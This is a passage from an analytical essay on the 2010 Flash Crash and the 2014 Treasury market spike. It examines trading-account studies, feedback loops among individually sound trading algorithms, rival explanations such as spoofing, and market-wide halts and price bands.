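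This left some shares with almost no real buyers. Market orders to sell went to the best bids left, which were sometimes stub quotes, orders at absurd prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote. Some buyers also traded against stub quotes and paid up to $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. Many of the orders came from small investors, including stop-loss orders that the fall had triggered. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

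The automatic pauses are perhaps a clearer case of harmful interaction than the large sale. It is prudent for one firm to stop trading when prices look impossible, and the firm can test whether its program stops at the right threshold. But that test would not show how many competitors had a similar threshold, or who would still be buying when they all stopped.

### Evidence from trading accounts

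The most detailed study of the futures market is by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*. They obtained the CME's confidential records of every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May. Each record identified the accounts of the buyer and the seller, gave the time to the second, and marked which side had traded against an order already waiting in the book. (The published article labels 2:32 as Central Time in a quotation. It was 2:32 Eastern, and the article's own analysis starts at 1:32 Central.)

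More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days. To find the intermediaries among them, Kirilenko and colleagues used only data from 3, 4 and 5 May, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the grouping. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute position had to stay close to that final position, typically within 0.5 percent of daily volume. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. These labels describe how the accounts traded, and neither group had a formal duty to buy or sell.

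| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Limit of joint inventory over the four days | about 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |

Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, or 8 percent of the large sale, on 6 May or on the days before. During the fall, investors reducing longer-term positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building up such positions bought, which was far more than the intermediaries had ever held. Another group of traders, which probably included many arbitrageurs, took on most of these contracts. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

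Kirilenko and colleagues then examined whether the intermediaries had changed how they traded. For each second *t*, they related the change in a group's inventory to recent price changes:

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + *δy*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₀Δ*p*ₜ + *β*₁Δ*p*ₜ₋₁ + … + *β*₂₀Δ*p*ₜ₋₂₀ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *y* is the group's inventory, Δ*y* is its change from one second to the next, and Δ*p* is the change in price. The coefficient *δ* measures how the group adjusts a position it already holds. It was negative for both groups, because they tend to sell what they have bought. The *β* coefficients measure how the group trades when the price is moving or has moved in the last 20 seconds. The constant is *α*, and *ε* is what the equation does not explain.

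On the three ordinary days, market makers tended to buy in seconds when the price fell and sell when it rose, which is standard textbook behavior. High-frequency traders did the opposite. They were also good at trading just before a price change. They normally made 34 percent of the purchases that filled waiting sell orders at the best offer. Their share was 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the best offer rose, and 15 percent of the first 100 at the new price. The pattern fits a theory in which fast traders take other traders' orders before their owners can update them.

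To test for a change, the researchers let every coefficient take one value while prices fell on 6 May, from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28, and another while they recovered. For the high-frequency traders, only one coefficient on a price change differed significantly during the fall. With more than twenty coefficients, one such result could easily be chance, and a joint test also showed no significant change. The market makers' coefficients did change, and in the joint test the probability of such a result by chance was below 1 percent.

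The groups also handled their inventories differently. High-frequency traders, who usually held few contracts, sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, while market makers kept what they had bought until after it. The high-frequency traders therefore added to the selling at the worst moment by following their usual pattern.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) first circulated the study as a working paper, and their 2014 revision goes further, concluding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. On a calm day, a trader who takes the last few contracts at the best bid only makes a small price move happen some milliseconds sooner. When nearly everyone is selling, doing this uses up the remaining bids faster, and slower traders have less reason to keep bidding. The researchers couldn't measure how much this cost slower traders, because the CFTC had closed academic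 access to the data after their first results came out. The journal version presents the link between inventories and prices without any claim about cause.

The study is not fully independent of the official report, so any agreement between them about the futures market should not count as two separate confirmations. Kirilenko worked for the CFTC, several of his co-authors had worked for it or under contract to it, and the regulators' staffs based part of their narrative on an early version of the paper.

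### The same behaviour with a different result

A tester who received the high-frequency traders' complete records on the evening of 5 May would have had three days of live trading against real competitors, which is better evidence than any replay. The tester would have seen programs that kept their inventories small and traded consistently while the market stayed orderly. The programs traded in much the same way during the crash the next afternoon.

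As far as the records show, the high-frequency programs did on 6 May what they had done all week. The orders they met were different, because there was a very large seller and fewer people were willing to buy. In the notation used earlier for replay, the rule that generates *x*₁ was the same as on the earlier days, but the other *x*'s were different, so *F* gave a different result. This is the strongest evidence that testing algorithms one at a time can miss a danger. Testing each program more thoroughly would be the remedy if the programs had malfunctioned, but the records don't show that they did.

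A test that finds no significant change doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially since the fall lasted only 808 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues pooled the 16 accounts, which could have hidden one firm trading more cautiously while another did the reverse. They also saw only completed trades, so they couldn't tell whether high-frequency traders cancelled many of their bids during the fall. Those cancellations may matter as much as sales. The argument also doesn't extend to the market makers, whose behaviour did change.

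A different result could also have a simpler cause, and Daly blames a huge, badly designed order. He calls the sale an inopportune trade that could have happened to anyone, denies that the cause was systemic, and questions the wisdom of using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for so large an order. He is right that part of the problem can be seen without simulating anybody else. A reviewer who read the program's settings would have noticed that it had no price limit. A sensible limit would have made it stop or slow down as the market fell.

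But the settings alone don't explain why the program finished in 20 minutes or why the price rose while the program was selling fastest. The program's speed depended on how much everyone else traded, and the price depended on how other traders responded.

### Whether the algorithms had passed their tests

No public record appears to show how the mutual fund company or the high-frequency firms had tested their algorithms before 6 May, who had approved them, or what the tests found. The claim that each algorithm had passed its test is therefore an inference. The rules described earlier aren't evidence of how these firms tested their algorithms, because regulators adopted those rules after the crash.

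Each program would probably have passed a test of whether it followed its instructions. The mutual fund company's program sold at the rate its user had chosen, the high-frequency accounts followed their usual pattern, and the firms' automatic pauses stopped trading when prices passed the thresholds. A more demanding test of the selling program, with falling prices and rising volume, might have caused alarm, but nobody outside the firms knows whether they ran one.

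### Rival explanations

In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, read the official report as evidence that there was "no one culprit". Other observers thought the report had identified the wrong culprit or missed one.

In a statement in October 2010, the CME defended the large seller by pointing out that the program had sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The figures in the official report support this, since the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause. The CME also stressed that the program made up less than 9 percent of the volume while it was active. This is a weaker defence, because a seller's share of volume can be small while its share of the net selling is large if intermediaries trade the same contracts many times over. The 35,000 contracts the program sold before the pause slightly exceeded the whole gap between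 longer-term sellers and buyers, though other longer-term investors had together sold more than the program did. The CME also had an interest in defending the seller, because it earns fees from trading and the crash had happened on its market.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller's program only placed sell orders in the book and waited for buyers, so it could not have used up the bids itself. Kirilenko and colleagues countered with a study of the seller's trading by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. If Menkveld and Yueshen's data are right, Nanex's claim is wrong, because market orders trade immediately. Even so, the program could have waited for buyers with up to half of its orders.

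When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis and sell SPY until the prices match again. This lets a large seller of futures reach buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken during the crash and the recovery, so E-mini sellers had to rely on the few buyers left in the futures market.

The preliminary figures partly fit this explanation. At their lowest points SPY was down 10.12 percent and the E-mini 9.18 percent, a wide gap for two products that follow the same index. However, the two lows may not have come at the same second, and SPY's low included trades made after most of its own buyers had gone. The account records also show probable arbitrageurs buying large numbers of E-minis during the fall. The two studies would be consistent if the arbitrage worked at first and failed near the bottom, which may be what happened.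 In that case Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation adds to the thesis, because a firm that tests its program on one market's order book can't observe whether traders elsewhere will keep the two markets connected.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked at the hours before the crash. They studied what they call order-flow toxicity, the danger that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do and will therefore lose money. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume *V* and compares the estimated buying and selling in each:

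VPIN = average of |*V*(buy) − *V*(sell)| / *V* over the last *n* blocks.

If sellers initiated trades in 7,000 of a block's 10,000 contracts and buyers initiated the other 3,000, the block has an imbalance of 0.4. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high readings well before 2:32 and took them as a sign that market makers had growing reason to leave. This would help explain why the order book was so thin when the large sale began.

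Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed the result. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash and that its apparent predictive power came mostly from its mechanical link with trading volume. The official report establishes without VPIN that the waiting buy orders had shrunk before the sale. It is less clear that toxic order flow was the reason, because worry about Greece could also have made market makers cautious.

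The last rival explanation became public in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, so that others see more supply or demand than exists. On 6 May Sarao's program kept large sell orders a little above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely traded. The authorities valued these orders at roughly $200 million and said they had helped to unbalance the order book before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

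Sarao's guilt doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. According to the authorities' own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. The data of Kirilenko and colleagues can't show how much he contributed either, because they leave out orders that never trade. At most, one can reasonably say that he may have made a thin market somewhat weaker. Spoofing works only when other traders or their programs react to the false orders, so it is also a form of interaction. But to the extent that Sarao contributed, the Flash Crash is a less pure example of sound algorithms doing harm together, because he designed his program to deceive the others.

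## How feedback builds between sound algorithms

In a feedback loop, an algorithm's action changes what other traders do, and their response changes the algorithm's next action. Each pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor called the loop gain. If a sale pushes the price down by 1 cent and the loop gain is 0.5, the reactions push it down by another half cent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total fall of 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 cents. With a loop gain of 0.9, the total is 10 cents. With a loop gain of 1 or more, the fall continues until the gain drops or something outside the loop stops it.

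The events of 6 May 2010 suggest four such loops. Each begins with a rule that a careful firm has good reason to adopt.

### Selling a share of the volume

An execution algorithm with participation rate *p* sells *s* = *pV* contracts a minute, where *V* is the market's volume in the previous minute. The rule looks prudent because a busy market can usually take a larger order than a quiet one. According to a statement in Benefits Canada's *Do We Really Need the Speed?*, traders normally expect less market impact if they keep to a single-digit percentage of volume, which was the purpose of the 9 percent setting in 2010.

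But volume also includes trades among intermediaries who will soon sell again. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders follow different strategies and hold positions for different lengths of time, so a contract can pass through several hands before it reaches someone who keeps it. Kyle conjectures that automation adds to such trades, because market makers in the old trading pits could see one another and avoid trading among themselves, while high-frequency traders in an anonymous market often trade with one another by accident.

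Let each contract that the algorithm sells cause *m* further trades among intermediaries, and let *V*₀ be the volume from everyone else. The new volume is

*V* = *V*₀ + (1 + *m*)*s*.

The algorithm's next sale is *p* times this volume, so the loop gain is *p*(1 + *m*). If it is below one, sales settle at

*s* = *pV*₀ / (1 − *p*(1 + *m*)).

The table shows the contracts sold per minute when *p* is 0.09 and *V*₀ is 10,000.

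| *m* | Loop gain | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,952 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 900 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 5,862 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 20,154 | no limit |

Sales settle at about 0.10 *V*₀ when *m* is 0, 0.20 *V*₀ when it is 5 and 0.90 *V*₀ when it is 9. When *m* is above about 10.1, they grow without limit. With the same program and settings, an order for 75,000 contracts would take about 76 minutes when *m* is 0, 40 when it is 5 and 16 when it is 9.

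These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for 2010. Nobody has measured *m* for that day, and it would not have stayed constant. Kirilenko and colleagues report that total volume during the crash and recovery was 14 times the size of the large sale, but *m* can't be estimated from this number. If a program sells 9 percent of volume, total volume will always be about eleven times its own sales, whether or not it caused the other trades. A small share of volume also doesn't show that the program is safe. In the last row of the table, the program makes up only 7.4 percent of the volume in minute 10, when its sales are out of control.

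The model also leaves out the price, which would eventually attract buyers who keep their contracts. A real order also ends when the program has sold everything. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted hot-potato trading mattered much in 2010.

Market replay can't reveal this loop because the recording fixes *V*. If the recorded volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 a minute in the replay, or 989 if the tester adds the program's own trades to the volume. Both calculations leave out *m*. As with the Amazon prices, a recording made while the loop was running would also make a remedy look weaker than it is. Suppose the program ran live with an *m* of 9, and the recording shows the resulting volume of 100,000 contracts a minute. If the tester halves the participation rate to 4.5 percent, sales in the replay also halve, from 9,000 contracts a minute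 to 4,500. In the live market, the lower rate would also have reduced the volume, so sales would have settled at about 818.

With an *m* of 5, one program running alone has a loop gain of 0.54, and its sales settle quickly. If a second firm runs the same program at the same time, each program responds to the volume that both create. The loop gain doubles to 1.08, and sales grow without limit.

### Inventory limits

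A market maker limits how many contracts it will hold and sells when it gets near that limit. This protects the firm from a large loss if the price keeps falling. The rule is also easy to test, and on an ordinary day the firm can sell its surplus with hardly any effect on the price.

A market maker can reduce its position because other market makers are willing to buy. But when a large seller has sold heavily to all of them at once, one market maker can reduce its position only by adding to another's. The group can't sell until outside buyers arrive, and the price may have to fall a long way to attract them.

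Suppose *n* market makers each sell *b* contracts when the price falls by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows, and net sales of *D* contracts lower the price by one tick. Each one-tick fall then causes a further fall of *nb*/*D* ticks, a ratio called the loop gain. With 20 market makers, *b* = 50 and *D* = 2,000, the loop gain is 0.5, and repeated rounds of selling turn an initial fall of one tick into a total fall of two. A firm that tests its own rule with everyone else's orders fixed measures a loop gain of only 50/2,000, or 0.025.

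The high-frequency traders of 6 May fit this pattern. They bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the low point. Kirilenko and colleagues observed that by then these traders were competing with the large seller for the same buyers. The slower market makers are a counterexample, because they kept what they had bought until after the pause.

Market makers could avoid such sales by holding larger inventories, but this may not be profitable. In *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, Huang and Wang (2008) modeled a market in which being constantly present costs money. This cost keeps traders from trading at the same moment, even when their needs to buy and sell match perfectly. Occasional bursts of excess selling follow and can crash the market without any shock to the economy as a whole. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain the theory, market makers choose to carry less risk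 than absorbing a large temporary imbalance would require. Each market maker's choice is sensible given its costs. In a companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare*, Huang and Wang (2008) concluded that market forces do not lead to an efficient supply of liquidity.

Weill (2005), in *Leaning against the wind*, reached a more favourable result. In his model, competing market makers with access to enough capital supply as much liquidity as society would want, buying when selling pressure is large and selling when it eases. The data from 6 May 2010 fit the model only in part. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that Weill's market makers wait until after the initial drop to buy, while the intermediaries that day bought as prices fell.

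A shortage of capital can also turn a limit on buying into forced selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* studies traders who borrow part of the price of what they buy and pay the rest, called the margin, from their own capital. A trader's total margin can't exceed that capital.

Suppose a trader has $1 million, faces a 10 percent margin, and holds $10 million of shares. If prices fall by 2 percent, the trader loses $200,000. The shares are now worth $9.8 million, but the trader's remaining $800,000 supports only $8 million, so the trader must sell $1.8 million of shares. The sale lowers prices again and causes new losses for everyone who holds the same shares. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral.

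A margin spiral begins if lenders respond to the fall by demanding more margin. At a 12.5 percent margin, the trader's $800,000 supports only $6.4 million, and the forced sale grows to $3.4 million. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the two spirals together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that a small loss can make liquidity collapse suddenly. The market stays liquid when there is plenty of capital and becomes illiquid when there is very little. In between, both states are possible, and at some point a slight further loss forces the market from liquid to illiquid.

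Lenders who know that a price is low only because buyers are temporarily missing can accept less margin, since the price will probably recover. Lenders who can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news ask for more, which can make the fall worse. In October 1987, the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Such increases took days, so the margin spiral is probably too slow to explain a crash that lasted minutes. A loss spiral can run faster because a firm's software can continuously compare its losses with its limits.

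### Withdrawal from a volatile market

Many market makers cut back or stop trading when prices begin to swing, as many did in individual shares on 6 May, because the price of a waiting order may be badly wrong a second later. Withdrawing protects the firm but leaves fewer orders in the book, so the next sale of the same size moves the price further. The extra volatility then pushes other firms past the thresholds at which they withdraw.

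Kirilenko and colleagues describe how fast traders could speed this up. Suppose only 100 E-mini contracts remain at the best bid of 1,000.00. High-frequency traders see that the price is about to drop, sell those 100 contracts first and bid for 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back one tick lower and make $1,250 in total. A slower market maker whose bids were at 1,000.00 has bought at the old price. Repeated losses like this lead market makers to accept less inventory, and the most cautious leave when volatility rises.

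The trading records support parts of this account. The best prices changed about three times as often on 6 May as on each of the three days before. However, the high-frequency traders' share of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop fell from 55 percent to 39 percent. It should have risen if they had increasingly driven the process. They may still have used up more bids in total, because there were so many more price drops. The figures cover the whole day, so they can't show what changed in the worst minutes.

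Daly describes another withdrawal the same afternoon, by internalizers, which are firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. During the crash, they began sending some of these orders to the exchanges to avoid committing their own capital. They avoided a risk they could no longer judge, but the exchanges received more sell orders when there were few buyers.

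This loop can also strengthen the previous one, because a thinner book reduces *D*, the number of contracts it takes to move the price by one tick. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. If *D* shrank in the same proportion in the example of 20 market makers, the loop gain would rise from 0.5 to about 1.13. A fall that used to die out would then keep growing, even though the inventory rules had not changed.

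A thin market usually corrects itself, because sellers wait for a better price and other traders buy while the price is low. The large seller's program in 2010 had no price limit, so it did not wait. Buyers may hesitate if they can't tell why the price is low. *Market opacity and fragility* (2025) argues that automated trading deprives some traders of reliable, timely information, which makes them less able to share the risk. According to a summary by the business school IESE, these traders could absorb some of the selling if they understood the original imbalance. Without that information they become more cautious, and the shortage of liquidity can then reinforce itself.

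Kirilenko and colleagues suggest something similar happened in 2010. Long-term buyers were surprisingly slow to arrive, perhaps because some could not distinguish a shortage of buyers from bad economic news. This is one of several explanations they offer, and their data covered just one market.

### Arbitrage between markets

Arbitrage is among the safest trading strategies because a general rise or fall in prices affects both what an arbitrage program has bought and what it has sold, so the gains and losses largely cancel out. It also normally helps the market. Suppose a large sale pushes a futures contract from $100 to $98 while the matching shares stay at $100. Arbitrage programs buy the futures and sell the shares until both cost $99. The futures have recovered half their loss, but the shares have lost $1 even though nobody else was selling them.

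Arbitrage alone only spreads the fall between the two markets. A loop forms only if traders respond to the fall in shares by selling futures. Funds that own shares may do this to protect themselves, as the mutual fund company did on 6 May. Suppose they respond to each $1 fall in shares by selling enough futures to lower the futures price by $1.20. Arbitrage splits this fall between the two markets, so each drops by $0.60. The loop gain is 0.6, and the first $1 fall becomes $2.50. If the funds instead sold enough to lower futures by $2.50 for each $1 fall in shares, the loop gain would be 1.25. A test of the arbitrage program would show small, safe profits in both cases, and a test of the funds' hedging rule on futures data alone would miss how their selling lowers share prices and triggers more selling.

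In 2010, arbitrage clearly carried some of the selling from futures to the stock market, and Chilton describes widespread disruption within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the group containing many probable arbitrageurs added about 70,000 contracts to its position during the crash and recovery. There is less evidence that falling share prices then caused more selling of futures, which would complete the loop. Investors other than the mutual fund company also sold large numbers of futures, but the records do not show why.

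On the day of the October 1987 crash, shares in the S&P 500 index fell further than shares outside it, then rebounded the next day, according to a study by Marshall Blume, Craig MacKinlay and Bruce Terker that Kyle cites. Futures arbitrage directly affects shares in the index, because arbitrageurs have to trade them. The companies in the index also differ from others in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of arbitrage. But the quick rebound suggests that selling pressure caused part of the difference.

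Markets can also fall together without any arbitrage. A firm that loses money in one market has less capital for all the others, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to explain why liquidity often dries up in many shares at once. They cite a study of the New York Stock Exchange by Jay Coughenour and Mohsen Saad, which found that liquidity moved together more closely among shares handled by the same market-making firm than among other shares. The effect was stronger when the firm had less capital.

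### Feedback and similarity

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this kind of risk endogenous because it comes from how people in a market respond to one another, not from outside events. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed from side to side on its opening day in June 2000. Pedestrians who would not have fallen into step on a pavement did so on the bridge because they were all adjusting to the same motion to keep their balance, and their steps made the bridge sway more.

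Traders can use the same strategy without creating feedback, although people often blame market crashes on too many of them doing so. If a hundred identical programs each sell 100 shares at three o'clock regardless of the price, the price may drop sharply, but there is no feedback loop because no program's sale changes what another does next. Replay could even handle this case well. If 99 of the programs were trading on the day of the recording, it includes their orders, and they would have sent the same orders whatever the hundredth did.

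Identical programs can also calm a market, for example if all of them buy when the price falls. On Amazon, two copies of the profnath program would have slowly undercut each other, but the actual price spiral came from two different rules. The volume loop also involves very different programs, since one is designed to sell 75,000 contracts and the others to hold almost none. A regulator who looked for danger by counting the firms that use the same algorithm would miss both cases.

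Similarity between algorithms matters when it strengthens a feedback loop. In the inventory example, each additional market maker with the same rule adds 0.025 to the loop gain. Similarity and feedback probably both contributed in August 2007, when hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days. Funds with similar holdings had reason to sell the same shares, and each sale reduced the value of what the others still owned. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of one such strategy with a model in which traders all rush to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention the episode as a time when funding problems moved prices more than changes in the companies' value did.

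## How often interaction does harm, and what stops it

Trading algorithms react to one another all day, and prices usually stay orderly. Several research groups have obtained data detailed enough to show how the algorithms behave together, and most of their results are reassuring.

### Similar programs on ordinary days

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied trading among the euro, the dollar and the yen. In an earlier presentation, Chaboud and colleagues said their data ran from September 2003 to December 2007 and showed whether a human or a computer was on each side of a trade.

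Algorithmic trading improved prices by two measures. It reduced opportunities for triangular arbitrage, which means profiting from three exchange rates that don't match. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 143 yen. If it costs 144 yen, a trader can turn $1.30 into a euro, the euro into 144 yen, and the yen into about $1.31. Algorithmic trading also reduced how well one price change predicted the next. This predictability should be close to zero if prices adjust to news at once.

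The programs' strategies seemed to be highly correlated. Data on who traded with whom can reveal this, because programs that are all buying at the same moment can't trade with one another, so trades between two programs become rarer than chance would predict. But Chaboud and colleagues found no sign that the similarity made the market work worse, at least on average.

*Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for UK shares. It compares the trades of individual high-frequency firms with those of a group of investment banks. The high-frequency firms bought and sold at the same times as one another much more than the banks did, both in a single share and across different shares. The price changes that came with this shared trading were permanent, whereas they should have reversed if the trading had pushed prices too far. Benos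 and colleagues therefore concluded that the firms were mostly reacting to the same information.

Neither result rules out an occasional disaster. US stock exchanges are open for about 98,000 minutes a year, and the Flash Crash lasted 36 of them, or 0.04 percent, so it would barely affect a yearly average. The UK data also came in ten-second intervals, according to Central Banking's *BoE research finds high-frequency trading makes prices more efficient*, so the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading in 2010 would cover only two or three of them.

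### When prices move sharply

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied US data from 2008 and 2009, a period that includes the worst of the financial crisis but predates the Flash Crash. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during extreme price moves by taking the other side of slower traders' trades. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves.

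When several shares made extreme moves at once, however, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. An earlier version of the paper, which FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* summarises, had presented them more simply as a stabilising force. Risk probably explains the difference between one share and many. A firm that buys one falling share can sell similar shares to protect itself, but when they are all falling it is likely to reach its inventory limit and need to sell. A tester who examined such a firm's program one share at a time could therefore correctly find that it calms the market in each share, but miss what it does when many fall together.

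Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion in *HFTs and Flash Events*, a draft study of 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010. They examined crashes lasting 1.5 seconds and found, judging by the balance of buying and selling, that high-frequency traders made these extreme moves significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. They call the fast traders' overall behaviour ambiguous, but say this result contradicts Brogaard and colleagues. Both studies could be right if fast traders add to a fall in its first second and buy shortly afterwards.

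In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched stock-market data recorded to the millisecond and found large numbers of extreme price moves that lasted less than a second. They argue that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to intervene. In a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots that trade* (2013), Johnson attributes these moves to crowds of algorithms that adopt the same behaviour and attack the same part of the market.

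Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had offered a simpler explanation in 2012, based on the trading rules. An American exchange normally can't fill an order at a worse price than another exchange displays, but the rule protects only the best price at each exchange. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to take those best prices while trading through successively worse prices on one exchange. If that exchange's book is thin, its price can jump even though other exchanges still have plenty of orders just beyond their best prices. A single large order can cause this, and a good replay of the order book would show it. A list of price spikes doesn't identify who traded, so it can't show which explanation is right, and the number of spikes is a poor estimate of how often algorithms do harm together.

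### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The market for US Treasury securities, the debt of the federal government, is the most liquid of its kind in the world. On the morning of 15 October 2014, prices there rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes, for no obvious reason. Staff of five US agencies investigated and reported their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

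A Treasury security makes fixed payments, so its yield, the annual return to a buyer, falls when its price rises. At 8:30 the government published slightly weak retail sales figures. Such news would normally lower the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but this time the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Then, with no further news, it dropped from 2.02 percent at 9:33:19 to 1.86 percent at 9:39:39, and returned to 1.99 percent by 9:44:35. Since 1998 the yield had moved further within one day only three times, each time after a major policy announcement.

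The staffs had order and trading records from the main electronic markets for Treasury securities and futures, and compared them with records from 16 other days. They found no mistyped order and no trade large enough to explain the spike. Somebody bought 3,000 ten-year futures contracts, worth about $300 million, at 9:33:45, and another purchase of 2,100 followed 22 seconds later. Orders of this size were common on the other days and generally did not move prices much. This time, traders did not fully replace the sell orders that the purchases had used up. The volume of orders waiting in the ten-year book had already shrunk, and from 9:30 to 9:45 it averaged about a fifth of its usual level.

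Two groups did most of the trading. Principal trading firms trade with their own money, almost entirely by algorithm. Bank-dealers also trade for customers and use more manual methods. The table shows their shares of trading in the ten-year security and its futures contract, and the share of self-trades, in which the same firm was both buyer and seller.

| | Price rising, 9:33–9:39 | Price falling, 9:39–9:45 |
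|---|---|---|
| Principal trading firms, securities | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Bank-dealers, securities | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Bank-dealers, futures | 14.1% | 24.5% |
| Self-trades, securities (5.6% on other days) | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Self-trades, futures (2.7% on other days) | 11.5% | 4.8% |

The principal trading firms kept their bids and offers close together but reduced the amounts. The bank-dealers moved theirs further apart, and for short periods offered nothing for sale in the securities market. Either is a sensible way for one firm to limit its risk, but together they left the order book very thin.

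The principal trading firms also ran at least two kinds of algorithm against each other. As prices rose, some of their programs sold as market makers, while others bought aggressively. Most of these purchases increased the buyer's existing position, rather than covering what a market maker had just sold, which the staffs had considered as an explanation. The sales and purchases roughly cancelled out, so the group's total position hardly changed while the price swung widely.

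Self-trades are an extreme case of interaction, since two programs from the same firm may be trading with each other. While prices rose, self-trades made up almost a fifth of net aggressive buying in the ten-year security. A firm could test for self-trades in advance because it has the code of both programs.

Algorithms may also have affected one another through the exchange's computers. Just before the spike, a few firms cancelled a very large number of futures orders priced far from the market. These orders were unlikely to trade, but processing the cancellations slowed the exchange for everyone. Some firms' programs monitor this delay and trade differently when it grows. The staffs could not establish whether this contributed to the spike.

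Trading never stopped, and the electronic markets cancelled no trades afterwards. The futures exchange had circuit breakers, which pause trading after extreme price moves, but the electronic markets for the securities themselves had none. The reversal began when the rising price brought large sell orders into view. These orders had already been in the order book, but futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side. Most of the orders never traded, but seeing them may have led other traders to change what they were doing.

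The FIA (2015), whose Principal Traders Group represents these firms, welcomed the finding that they had kept supplying liquidity with narrow spreads. That is accurate, but it leaves out how much smaller their orders had become and that other programs in the same group of firms were driving the price.

This event is better evidence than the Flash Crash that a market can swing violently without one dominant trader. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the staffs called their findings preliminary and never identified a cause. Their data also excluded dealers' direct trades with customers, as well as swaps and options. Some traders suspected that dealers had hedged options by buying as prices rose, which would be another feedback loop, but there was little data to check this.

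### Halts and price bands

After the Flash Crash, US regulators strengthened the controls that apply to everyone in the market, rather than trying to predict which algorithms would react badly to one another. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* explains that the circuit breaker used the Dow Jones index until regulators revised the rules.

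In May 2012, the SEC approved a system for individual shares called limit up-limit down. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange, describes how it works. Each share has a reference price, normally its average price over the last five minutes, and exchanges may not trade the share outside a band around that price. For large companies and actively traded funds priced above $3, the band is 5 percent either way for most of the day and 10 percent in the first 15 and last 25 minutes.

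If the reference price is $10.00 in the middle of the day, the band runs from $9.50 to $10.50. If a seller uses up every bid down to $9.50, the rest of the order can't trade below that price. It waits at $9.50, which makes the best offer equal to the lower limit. If other traders don't buy the shares offered there and the seller doesn't cancel within 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the share for at least five minutes, and an auction sets the reopening price.

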